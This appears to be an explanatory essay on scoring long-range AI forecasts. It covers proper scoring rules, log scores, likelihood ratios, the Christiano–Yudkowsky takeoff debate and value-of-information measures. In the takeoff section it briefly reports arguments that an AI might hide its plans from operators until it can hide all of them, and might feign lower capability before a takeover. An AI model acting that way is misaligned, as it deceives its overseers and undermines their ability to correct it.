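# Scoring long-range AI forecasts when models of progress disagree

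## What is being scored, and the arithmetic of scoring

Long-range forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will match people at most kinds of work, how quickly the systems will improve after that, and how much the world will change as a result. They usually call the first threshold artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their definitions vary. Estimates from surveys, forecasting tournaments and research institutes differ widely. In spring 2026 a standing panel of AI experts estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the panel put, on average, 35% on an effect comparable to that of electricity, 24% on one comparable to that of agriculture, 11% on one comparable to that of the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% on something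 smaller.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, disagree about AI in 2040. Ana thinks that once AI systems can do most AI research, a feedback loop will compress years of progress into months. Ben thinks each improvement will be modest, and that everyone will see its effects before the next one comes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions and a third, in which shortages of hardware, data or ideas hold progress back however much AI contributes to research. Each position is a model of progress, meaning a set of beliefs about what drives AI progress that leads to forecasts about many events.

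Ana and Ben cannot settle their disagreement about 2040 now, and neither can point to a record of past success, since, as Sarma and colleagues note, nobody has a resolved AGI forecast to show. They can check only what happens over the next few years: test results, company revenues and the share of research that AI systems carry out. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, faced the same difficulty with forecasts of human extinction and similar catastrophes, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for the distant outcome are hard to find. The practical problem is how far a result in 2027 should move an onlooker towards Ana's or Ben's view of 2040. Part of the answer is arithmetic, but we first need to define what is being scored.

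### Forecast, forecaster and model of progress

A forecast is a probability for a stated event. The forecaster is the person who gave it, and may draw on several models of progress or none.

The gap between the three is visible in the work of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, lists his own estimates beside those of the group's quantitative models in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In April 2025 two versions of the model gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes the best human programmers. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete. By January 2026 the group had a new model. Lifland expected fully automated coding about a year and a half later than the model predicted, and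 AI at the level of top human experts about a year and a half earlier.

So if automated coding arrives on the model's date, the model gains more credit than Lifland does. A forecaster can also gain more credit than her model. Suppose Ana correctly forecasts a test score by extending a trend line that Ben accepts too. She deserves some credit for care, but her theory of feedback loops gains no credit relative to his, since he would have drawn the same line. When Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, gave rival probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the outcome scored their probabilities directly and their models of progress only indirectly. A result bears on a model to the extent that the model produced the forecast and the rival model would have produced a different one. For the forecaster,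 the result is one entry in a long record and partly reflects luck.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which sets the score equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened, fails because it rewards people for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a forecasting website, illustrates this with a forecast of whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who believes the chance is one in six, about 17%, has an expected score of 0.72 if they report that belief and 0.80 if they report 5%.

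A proper scoring rule gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) states the condition for a score that works as a penalty. S(P, Q) is the penalty a forecaster expects if they believe Q and announce P. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so that no announcement has a lower expected penalty than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every dishonest announcement has a higher expected penalty.

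The Brier score is the best-known example. For a yes-or-no event it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of yes and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If Ana gives a 70% probability that an AI system will pass some test by the end of next year, she scores 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. If she believes her forecast, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she still believed 70% but announced 90% to sound bolder, her expected penalty would be 0.25.

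The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, though Waghmare and Ziegel put a minus sign in front, which makes lower scores better. In base 2, a forecaster who gave the outcome 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. Ana's 70% scores −0.51 if the system passes and −1.74 if it fails.

A confident forecast that turns out wrong can lose far more under the log score than under the Brier score. The worst possible Brier score on a yes-or-no question is 1, while the log score has no limit on how bad it can get. Under the log score, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.01 if the event happens and loses a further 3.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gave zero probability to the actual outcome scores minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by not accepting yes-or-no forecasts below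 0.1% or above 99.9%. Niall MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction contests on football tournaments. After it switched to log scores, some players staked everything on one result towards the end and finished with minus infinity.

The rules can also rank the same people differently. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines a match in which Brazil beats Ghana. One player had given 50% to a Brazilian win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss; another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The log score favours the second player because it uses only the probability given to the actual result. The first player has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, because with three possible outcomes that score also depends on how a forecaster spread probability over the results that did not occur. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank a pair of imperfect forecasters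 differently even over an infinite run of questions. Anyone comparing Ana with Ben therefore has to choose a rule and justify the choice.

### Why the log score suits chains of events

Models of progress usually predict a sequence of events, such as AI automating coding and then a large share of research. A grader has to decide whether to treat the sequence as one prediction or several, and this choice should not affect the score.

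The log score gives a sequence of forecasts the same total whether they are scored one at a time or as a single joint forecast. Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* illustrates this with a light that flashes red, green or blue. A forecaster gives 60% to green on the first flash, and green comes up. The forecaster then gives 25% to blue on the second, and blue comes up. Scored separately with base-2 logarithms, the forecasts earn −0.74 and −2, a total of −2.74. A single forecast of "green, then blue" has a probability of 60% × 25% = 15%, and the logarithm of 15% is also −2.74. The totals match because probabilities multiply along a chain and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Yudkowsky requires this invariance and shows that only a logarithmic score satisfies it.

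The Brier score does not have this property, which can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose Ana and Ben both forecast two milestones (checkable events on the way to a later outcome), and both milestones occur.

| | First milestone | Second, given the first | Both | Brier, step by step | Brier, as one event | Log score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 65% | 65% | 42% | 0.245 | 0.33 | −1.24 |
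| Ben | 90% | 50% | 45% | 0.260 | 0.30 | −1.15 |

For the same forecasts and outcomes, Ana wins on the Brier score if the grader adds up the scores for each step, and Ben wins if the grader treats the two steps as one event. On the log score, Ben is slightly ahead either way.

Fong and Holmes (2019) show in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log probability a model gives to any dataset equals the sum of its log scores on each item, when each forecast uses the items already seen. The order of the items does not change the total.

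The probability scored for each item must take account of the items already seen. Suppose Ben gives 50% to each of two milestones, but thinks the second is 90% likely if the first arrives. If both arrive, his score is the logarithm of 50% × 90%, or −1.15. A grader who multiplies the two 50% figures gets 25% and a score of −2, which lowers Ben's score by 0.85 by treating the milestones as independent when he didn't believe they were. This mistake is easy to make because one underlying cause often drives many AI milestones together. To avoid it, the grader needs a joint forecast, which gives probabilities for combinations of outcomes, and not just a list of separate probabilities.

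### Likelihood ratios and bits of evidence

Deciding which of two models to believe requires comparing them on the same event, because a score on its own does not show this. The likelihood ratio is the probability one model assigned to what happened, divided by the probability the other assigned. If Ana's model gave a milestone a 60% chance and Ben's gave it 30%, and the milestone is reached, the ratio of Ana's model to Ben's is 2.

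By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the models after the result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is 2 in favour of Ana's model. An onlooker who thought the two models equally likely, at odds of 1:1, should now hold odds of 2:1 in favour of Ana's, a probability of 67% if one of the two must be right. Someone who began at odds of 1:4 should apply the same ratio, move to 1:2, and still think Ben's model more likely.

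The base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives the evidence in bits. A ratio of 2 is one bit, which doubles the odds, and a ratio of 8 is three bits. The number of bits is also the difference between the two log scores (here −0.74 minus −1.74), so bits from successive results add up just as log scores do, under the same condition about taking earlier results into account. If the milestone does not arrive, the probabilities for that outcome were 40% and 70%, and the evidence favors Ben's model by 0.8 of a bit. In the table above, where both milestones arrived, the two forecasts for the pair were 45% and 42%. The evidence from that result is less than a tenth of a bit, so an onlooker's odds should barely change.

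The ratio only compares the two models. Probabilities of 60% and 30% give one bit, and so do 2% and 1%, although in the second case both models did badly and may be wrong.

The other caution is that a vague forecast can score worse than a definite one even when the idea behind the vague forecast is right and the other is wrong. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 data points scattered around a sloping line and compared a model that allowed for a slope with one that assumed none. When the sloping model started from a modest range of possible slopes, it scored 4.7 bits higher. When it started from an enormous range that included slopes in the hundreds, the flat model scored 2.9 bits higher, because the sloping model had spread its probability so thinly that it gave little to the data that occurred. Someone who expects fast AI progress but doesn't say how fast, or in what order, runs the same risk,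 since the score depends on the forecast as stated.

### Why "AGI in 2050" is not enough

Most public AI forecasts give a single year, usually a median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. A grader can technically score a median by measuring how many years it missed by. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that this measure, absolute error, suits a median, and that using a measure that doesn't match the forecast produces nonsensical results. In one of its simulations, a "statistician" knows exactly how a volatile price behaves and forecasts its true mean every day. The statistician's absolute error is 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a "pessimist" who forecasts 0.05 every day. The grader therefore has to know whether the forecaster meant a median, a mean or some other summary.

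Journalists have mixed up these summaries in AI forecasting. The AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers compared the year its forecasters had once thought most likely with the later output of a different model, run with every input set to its median. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had in fact moved his median from 2028 to the end of 2030.

Even a correctly labelled median is no use to Ana and Ben today. Nobody can measure its error until AGI arrives, and the error is undefined if AGI never does. A median of 2050 also doesn't specify a probability for any earlier event, so they can't use it to compute a likelihood ratio.

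A full distribution spreads probability over all possible dates, including "never", so a grader can read off a forecast for any deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for part of one. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we simplify by treating these as one person's views, multiplying gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065, and 20% for no such agreement this century. Reporting 2050 as the median date without the condition therefore implies a 50% chance by that year, when the forecast gives 40%.

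Quantities work the same way as dates. The panel's experts also forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Their median was 3.4 hours. Whether a result of six hours should have surprised them depends on how much probability they had put above six hours, which the median does not show. For questions with a continuous answer, Metaculus asks for a whole probability curve and takes the logarithm of its height at the true value, so forecasters score well if they concentrated probability near the answer, but not if they put it elsewhere or spread it thinly.

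Two people can share a median forecast and still differ in important ways. Suppose Ana and Ben both put 50% on AGI by 2050, but Ana puts 10% on its arrival by the end of 2030 and Ben puts 1%. If AGI arrives by then, Ana's model gains 3.3 bits on Ben's, and an onlooker's odds shift tenfold in its favor. If it doesn't, Ben's model gains 0.14 bits, which turns odds of 1:1 into 1.1:1 in its favor. Both think the second outcome is much more likely, so if they score only AGI's arrival, they should expect to reach 2031 with their disagreement almost unchanged. To make faster progress, they need to score other events to which their models already assign clearly different probabilities.

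## Getting checkable predictions out of each model of progress

Few people who hold a model of AI progress have published probabilities for the next few years. To score such a model, a grader first has to work out its implied predictions, which are forecasts that follow from the model even if its holder never stated them. These can be hard to find. In September 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several long online sessions looking for a near-term question on which they disagreed, and finished without a bet. They later agreed on one about the Mathematical Olympiad.

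They disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Each had a sequence of events in mind, and two other groups have since published their own.

### Four sequences of milestones

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he makes the testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a summary of the debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years.

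The earlier steps come from a chat transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano expects poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and so on, until people and AI systems together do AI research twice as fast as before. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. By then, he expects investors to have put trillions of dollars into AI, largely in the hope of future profit.

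Yudkowsky expects an abrupt takeoff. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year, with no phase of very rapid growth, until an AI kills everyone almost at once. Impressive prototypes may exist before then, but regulators and slow-moving companies keep most of them out of the economy. He suggests, for instance, that the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, which would have gone on sale a few years later.

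In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and then speed up AI research. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task, follows around the end of that year. Christiano also expects faster research to make further research faster still, but in an economy that AI has already changed.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it considers normal technologies even though they transformed society. On this model, people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, which limits its effects however fast the laboratories move. In slides presenting the paper, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In the subtitle of a later essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor state that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

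| Milestone | Christiano | Yudkowsky | *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Do the models part here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools improve and gain users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, perhaps for years |
| AI automates most coding | After gradual improvement | No firm forecast | Early 2027 | One more technology to adopt | On speed |
| AI doubles the pace of AI research | Yes, then doubles it again within months | Not needed before the break | Around the time of automated coding | No sudden impact follows | Yes |
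| World output doubles in four years | Yes, before any one-year doubling | No | No time for it | No, effects take decades | Yes |
| AI far exceeds human ability | In an economy already transformed | In near-normal life | Around the end of 2027 | No sudden impact follows | Yes |

All four models are compatible with several years of better tools, more users and rising test scores. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. Steady progress during those years should therefore barely change the models' relative odds.

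Only Christiano expects the four-year doubling. The entry for *AI 2027* is inferred from its dates, which put less than a year between automated coding and superintelligence. The table describes models, and the people who hold them may be less certain. Christiano, for example, still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Alexander's summary.

### Why Christiano and Yudkowsky expect different things

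In Christiano's view, a slightly worse version of a useful machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody builds and sells it first. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. He argues that it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train an AI that merely transformed the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. He finds sudden leaps mostly in areas where few people have been working, as when a single programmer's hobby becomes a large laboratory's project. They are less likely in an industry that has already spent trillions, because it has used up its easy gains.

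The historical record gives him some support. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only in prehistory, between 4000 and 3000 BC and most likely also between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Yudkowsky replies that small changes in a design can produce enormous changes in what it does. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away if each fission triggers 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing if each triggers 1.001. If self-improving AI systems behave like this, Christiano may be right that a mediocre self-improver will precede an excellent one, but perhaps only by days. Behaviour can also change abruptly while ability improves smoothly. For example, an AI that can hide most of its plans from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of them before acting.

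Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of our brain design, yet they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness at every step. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap, but only because nobody had tried to sell the products before. This argument persuaded Alexander to give the chimpanzee comparison little weight. It does not rebut the nuclear comparison, because developers can try as hard as they like to produce a chain reaction and still get almost nothing until they pass the threshold.

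A second transcript, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), narrows the disagreement. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher of AI timelines, asked how long an AI would take to improve itself from below human level to far above it. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accepted that an AI able to do this in two hours would come after one that needed two years. Christiano thought the time required might halve each year at the current rate of progress. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate the world would have years of warning, even if progress sped up along the way. Yudkowsky thought the time might drop directly from infinity, for systems that cannot do it at all, to something short. This states their disagreement precisely, but they could not bet on it because nobody can measure this time for an existing system.

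### The search for a bet

Christiano said he would bet on almost anything. He invited Yudkowsky to name a quantity or a yes-or-no question, and suggested some areas: the economic value of language and coding models after two, five and ten years, their benchmark scores, robotics, the wages and sizes of various industries, and the amount of computing a dollar would buy. He was also willing to bet on what a third person would think of progress in machine learning five years later. In public comments that autumn he added investment in AI, the valuations of AI companies, and technologies unrelated to AI, such as solar power and fusion.

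Yudkowsky accepted none of these. Asked whether computer chips would keep improving on trend for three more years, he said he would predict the same as Christiano. Both knew how superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) work, and both would start by extending the trend line. Yudkowsky expected some trends to break sharply upwards but could not say which, so he would have needed to bet on a portfolio of them. Christiano was ready to accept any way of counting such breaks, but the two never settled on one.

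They came closest with Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released. Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it advanced rapidly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought he might be persuaded to bet on anything except Christiano's smooth path. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would land above or below some figure, because big jumps in value would surprise him. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition could hold revenue down while the value to users rose sharply. They did not find a measure of jumpiness that both would accept.

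Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and agreed that it would look like Christiano's model coming true. But Yudkowsky could win a bet on it only once the world had ended. A question that can resolve in only one side's favour makes a poor wager, but it can still supply evidence if the grader gives the other side a little credit for each year in which the predicted event doesn't happen.

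By this point Christiano was frustrated. Yudkowsky had said that events repeatedly surprised people who reasoned like Christiano, and cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016. Christiano replied that someone whose view leads to no disagreements about the near term should not claim credit for its predictions or blame the rival view for bad ones.

The AlphaGo case supports his view. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had not disagreed at the time. He also said that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend about to break. In the transcript, Christiano cites no forecast of his own from before the match, so there are no rival probabilities from which to calculate a likelihood ratio. The size of the surprise was also uncertain. Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successors were five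 or six years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to about ten the same day.

Yudkowsky could still be right about takeoff, since a true model can make the same predictions as competing models for decades.

Before finishing, Yudkowsky and Christiano each described what would persuade him that the other's model was right. Yudkowsky said that an onlooker should start leaning weakly towards Christiano's model if spending on individual AGI projects passed $50 billion. Spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's model as under his own, which is 4.3 bits of evidence. He would take Christiano's model as confirmed if Tesla were preparing a factory that could duplicate itself, including its chips, solar panels and mined materials. Christiano would count slow growth of the AI industry as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's model. He would say the same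 of AI that seemed very clever but added little economic value, or of a large break in the relation between model size and performance. These statements were more useful than most of the proposed bets because they tie each model to observable events and, in one case, give a likelihood ratio.

### What to ask the holder of a model

Much of the trouble in 2021 came from looking for a bet before anyone had stated a distribution. A grader can ask each forecaster for a distribution first. Take next year's revenue from AI coding tools. Ben, who expects steady progress, might give 20% to revenue below 1.5 times the current level, 60% to revenue between 1.5 and 3 times that level, and 20% to anything higher. Ana, who expects sudden leaps, might give 30%, 30% and 40%. Steady growth, the middle range, would then count as one bit of evidence for Ben's model, and a leap above it would count as one bit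 for Ana's. Ana can gain from a leap without knowing when one will come, as long as she commits to a higher probability for it than Ben does.

When people decline to give a distribution, their opponents are tempted to supply one, as Christiano later did for believers in fast takeoff. He supposed that on their view the yearly revenue of general AI systems before takeoff could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Once revenue reached $1 billion, two of the six steps had been ruled out, and the odds should have moved by a factor of 3/2 towards slow takeoff. At $100 billion the total factor would be 3, or 1.6 bits.

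The researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, objected that this attributed claims to him that he had not made. He argued that the conservation of energy does not predict the half-life of tritium, and nobody considers that a flaw in the law. Likewise, his belief in fast takeoff did not help him predict revenue from present-day systems, which he would forecast by looking at their markets. Christiano answered that a claim about takeoff speed does include the claim that such systems will not transform the world first. Both points seem right. Fast takeoff places some limit on earlier revenue, but it doesn't imply that all amounts below that limit are equally likely. A grader should therefore ask the person who holds the view for their probability distribution, and which parts of it would change if they gave up the view.

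Forecasters can avoid some arguments about dates by predicting which of two milestones will come first, since the order can be right even if both happen two years late. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if romantic chatbots passed $1 billion a year in revenue before self-driving cars passed $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves freely, though he worried that a restricted driving service might earn $10 billion sooner. Christiano did not know what driving freely meant, so they still needed to define the events before they could test their disagreement about the order.

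Christiano also listed things that he thought would not happen before the four-year doubling of world output, or at least before that doubling had begun. They included prototype factories able to build other factories in under two years, and automated researchers that could run the kind of machine-learning experiments done in 2020 without human input. If either appears while the economy is growing normally, his model has the order wrong, and we could see this before superintelligence arrives. Other orderings don't help compare the two men's models. For example, both men expected AI to pass a demanding Turing test, in which capable judges try hard to tell an AI from a person, only late in their sequences, so an early pass would count against both models and barely change the odds between them.

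Questions about trend breaks suit someone who expects surprises but cannot say where. Christiano suggested taking ten quantities and counting those that have a year with four times more change than any previous year. Suppose Ben gives each quantity a 5% chance of such a break and Ana gives each 20%. If the quantities are independent, Ben's probability of no breaks is 60% and Ana's is 11%, while their probabilities of two or more are 9% and 62%. Seeing no breaks would therefore be about 2.5 bits of evidence for Ben's model, and seeing two or more would be nearly 3 bits for Ana's. Because AI trends often move together, Ana and Ben should in practice forecast the number of breaks directly.

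The 2021 discussion also produced a method that takes less work. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Christiano each describe, off the cuff, where they thought AI would go over the next three years, and that someone review the results afterwards. A correct prediction by one would not count in his favor if the other had endorsed it in advance. The method gives no exact score, but it prevents either from claiming afterwards that his model had predicted whatever happened.

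### Assumptions that can excuse a miss

A model yields a forecast only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, which are beliefs about matters outside its main claim. If the forecast fails, someone who holds the model can blame an assumption instead. Christiano, for example, expects smooth progress because he expects the industry to have trillions of dollars behind it. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if an industry that had spent $100 billion in its whole history jumped to spending $1 trillion in a single year. He also thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people are unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing.

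In answer to a question from Yudkowsky, Christiano said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, always stopped AI from doubling the overall pace of research.

Yudkowsky's model depends on regulation. He thinks governments and large organisations will block most uses of AI, so he doesn't expect a world-ending AI to be preceded by somewhat weaker systems that appear as suddenly and earn fortunes. Christiano called this his main update from the first conversation, and noted that it meant they could no longer rely on money, which had been their only general way of measuring whether an advance mattered. Alexander adds that an AI planning a takeover might pretend to be less capable than it was, which would also hold growth down until it acted. Both assumptions are plausible, but together they make almost any decade of slow growth compatible with the world ending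 abruptly afterwards.

Christiano's test also assumes that gradual progress in AI will look gradual in world output. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that it might not, because AI could remain a small part of the economy until shortly before it became most of it. Suppose AI accounts for 0.01% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output then grows by 3%, 4%, 11%, 78% and 425% in successive years. AI grows at a constant rate, but output more than doubles within a year before any separate four-year doubling has had time to occur. Christiano could therefore be right that AI progress is gradual and still fail his own test. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects more generally to using output as the measure.

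The remedy is to put a probability on the assumption in advance and score it along with the forecast. Suppose Ben gives an 80% chance that investment in AI will double by the end of 2028, and a 75% chance that, if it does, AI will have doubled the pace of AI research by the same date. If both happen, his base-2 log score is −0.74. If investment doubles but the pace of research does not, he scores −2.3, because he gave that outcome a probability of 80% × 25%, or 20%. If investment does not double, he also scores −2.3, because he gave that outcome 20% too. He can still truthfully say that his forecast about research was never tested, but he scores no better than if it had been tested and failed.

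A grader can also look for areas where the assumption about regulation matters little. Yudkowsky said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as coding tools or romantic chatbots. Cotra suggested chip design, manufacturing and logistics, where companies could gain a great deal from AI without offering the public anything new. If weaker AI systems fail to produce large gains even in these areas, regulation is a poor explanation for the failure.

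Narayanan and Kapoor's model needs similar treatment, because it predicts effects that unfold over decades, which leaves little to check in this decade. If AI systems pass a difficult test and the economy hardly changes, they can attribute this to slow adoption. If the economy starts to change, they can still call the change gradual. They would have to say how fast adoption could go before it counted against their model. For example, they could give the largest share of some industry's work that AI could take over by 2030 if the model is right.

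## Choosing questions whose answers would divide the models

A single model of progress can imply hundreds of checkable predictions, and forecasters have time for only a few of them. Ana and Ben could spend a year predicting test scores on which they agree to within a few points. They could also pick a question on which they differ sharply but whose answer gives neither of them a reason to change their view of 2040. Before adopting a question, they need to check whether their models predict different answers and whether the answer would change anybody's view of 2040.

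### Expected evidence

Expected evidence is the average number of bits that a question will yield in favour of a model if that model is right. Suppose Ana's model gives a yes answer the probability p and Ben's gives it q. A yes earns Ana's model log2(p/q) bits against Ben's, and a no earns it log2((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Unless p and q are equal, one of these is a gain and the other a loss. If Ana's model is right, a yes comes with probability p, so on average her model gains

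p log2(p/q) + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q gives the average gain for Ben's model if his is right.

Questions about dramatic events can score poorly on this measure. If Ana's model gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and Ben's gives it 1%, its arrival would favor Ana's model by 3.3 bits, but the expected evidence is only 0.21 bits if Ana's model is right and 0.10 if Ben's is. A less dramatic milestone, to which Ana gives 60% and Ben 30%, can yield at most one bit, but its expected evidence is higher, at 0.28 bits if Ana's model is right and 0.27 if Ben's is. With forecasts of 80% and 20%, the expected evidence would be 1.2 bits whichever model is right.

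The wording of a question matters too. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast next year's revenue from AI coding tools. Ana gives a 30% chance to revenue below 1.5 times the current level, 30% to between 1.5 and 3 times, and 40% to anything higher. Ben gives the same ranges 20%, 60% and 20%. If Ana's model is right, asking whether revenue will pass 1.5 times its current level gives 0.04 bits of evidence on average, and asking whether it will pass 3 times gives 0.15. Asking whether it will fall between those levels gives 0.27, almost as much as scoring all three ranges. A question about a band around Christiano's smooth path would therefore probably have divided him and Yudkowsky better than the single revenue figure he suggested in 2021.

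### Value of information

Now suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will have changed the world at least as much as agriculture did, and Ben gives 10%. They consider asking whether AI systems will choose and run most of the experiments at a leading laboratory by the end of 2028. Ana says 80% and Ben says 20%, so the expected evidence is high, at 1.2 bits. But Ben thinks slow adoption will limit AI's effects whatever happens inside laboratories, and Ana thinks that if AI systems aren't running most of the experiments by the end of 2028, they will be soon afterwards, well before 2040. Neither answer would change either of their forecasts for 2040.

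They also consider asking whether a war or blockade will halve the world's supply of advanced chips by 2030. Both put the chance at 20%, so the expected evidence about whose model to believe is zero. The answer would still change both of their forecasts for 2040. Ana's would drop to 20% if it happened and rise to 70% if it didn't, while Ben's would drop to 2% or rise to 12%.

The question about experiments is still useful to an onlooker. Someone who thinks the two models equally likely starts at 35% for 2040, then moves to 50% after a yes or 20% after a no, because the answer is evidence about which model to trust. Ana and Ben don't change their forecasts only because each is certain of their own model. If Ana gave Ben's model even a 10% chance of being right, she would start at 55% and fall to about 45% after a no. People who say that such an answer could not change their forecast are therefore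 claiming to be nearly certain of their own model, perhaps without noticing.

Value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to improve their forecast on the larger question. The technical appendix to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Forecasting Research Institute, builds it from the same divergence. If U is the larger question and C the possible crux, the calculation compares the person's forecast for U after the answer with their forecast before it, and weights the two possible answers by how likely the person thinks they are:

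VOI = P(C) × D(U given C, U) + P(not C) × D(U given not C, U).

Here D(new, old) is the divergence formula with the new forecast as p and the old one as q. The result is the gain in log score on U that the person expects from learning the answer to C.

The institute's other study of AI risk, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), gives an example. A worried participant puts a 25% chance on AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. They give some reassuring event a 20% chance, and would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, since 20% of 6.2% plus 80% of 29.7% is 25%. The divergence between the new and old forecasts is 0.178 bits if the event happens and 0.008 bits if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of 0.042 bits.

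The researchers compare 0.042 bits with the maximum VOI, which is what this participant would gain on average from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. The participant would gain 2 bits if the answer was yes (25% probability) and 0.415 bits if it was no (75%), an average of 0.811. The crux therefore offers about 5% of the maximum.

This percentage allows comparison between people who start far apart. The same study describes a sceptic who starts at 1%, also gives a crux a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% or 0.41% depending on the answer. The sceptic's VOI is only 0.008 bits, less than a fifth of the worried participant's. But someone at 1% has little uncertainty to remove, and the crux would remove more than 9% of it.

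Raters need to supply only three numbers: their forecast for U, their forecast for C, and their forecast for U if C happens. Their forecast for U if C doesn't happen can be calculated from these. The three numbers must also be consistent. Someone who gives U a 1% chance and C a 20% chance cannot give U more than a 5% chance if C happens, because 20% of anything higher would exceed 1%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this rule at first.

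Some questions that sound important have no value by this measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's data repository, *adversarial-collab*, records the answers of a sceptic with the alias Eve, who put the risk from AI at 3%. One possible crux was whether, before 2030, at least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks would rely on AI and some breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve gave this a 15% chance, but her risk estimate would have stayed at 3% if both happened, so the question's VOI for her was zero.

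### Value of discrimination

While VOI concerns one person, value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people expect an answer to shrink their disagreement. The appendix to *Conditional Trees* first calculates Ana and Ben's current disagreement as the log score Ana would gain by adopting Ben's forecast if he were right, plus the log score Ben would gain by adopting hers if she were right. It then repeats the calculation with the forecasts they would hold after a yes and after a no.

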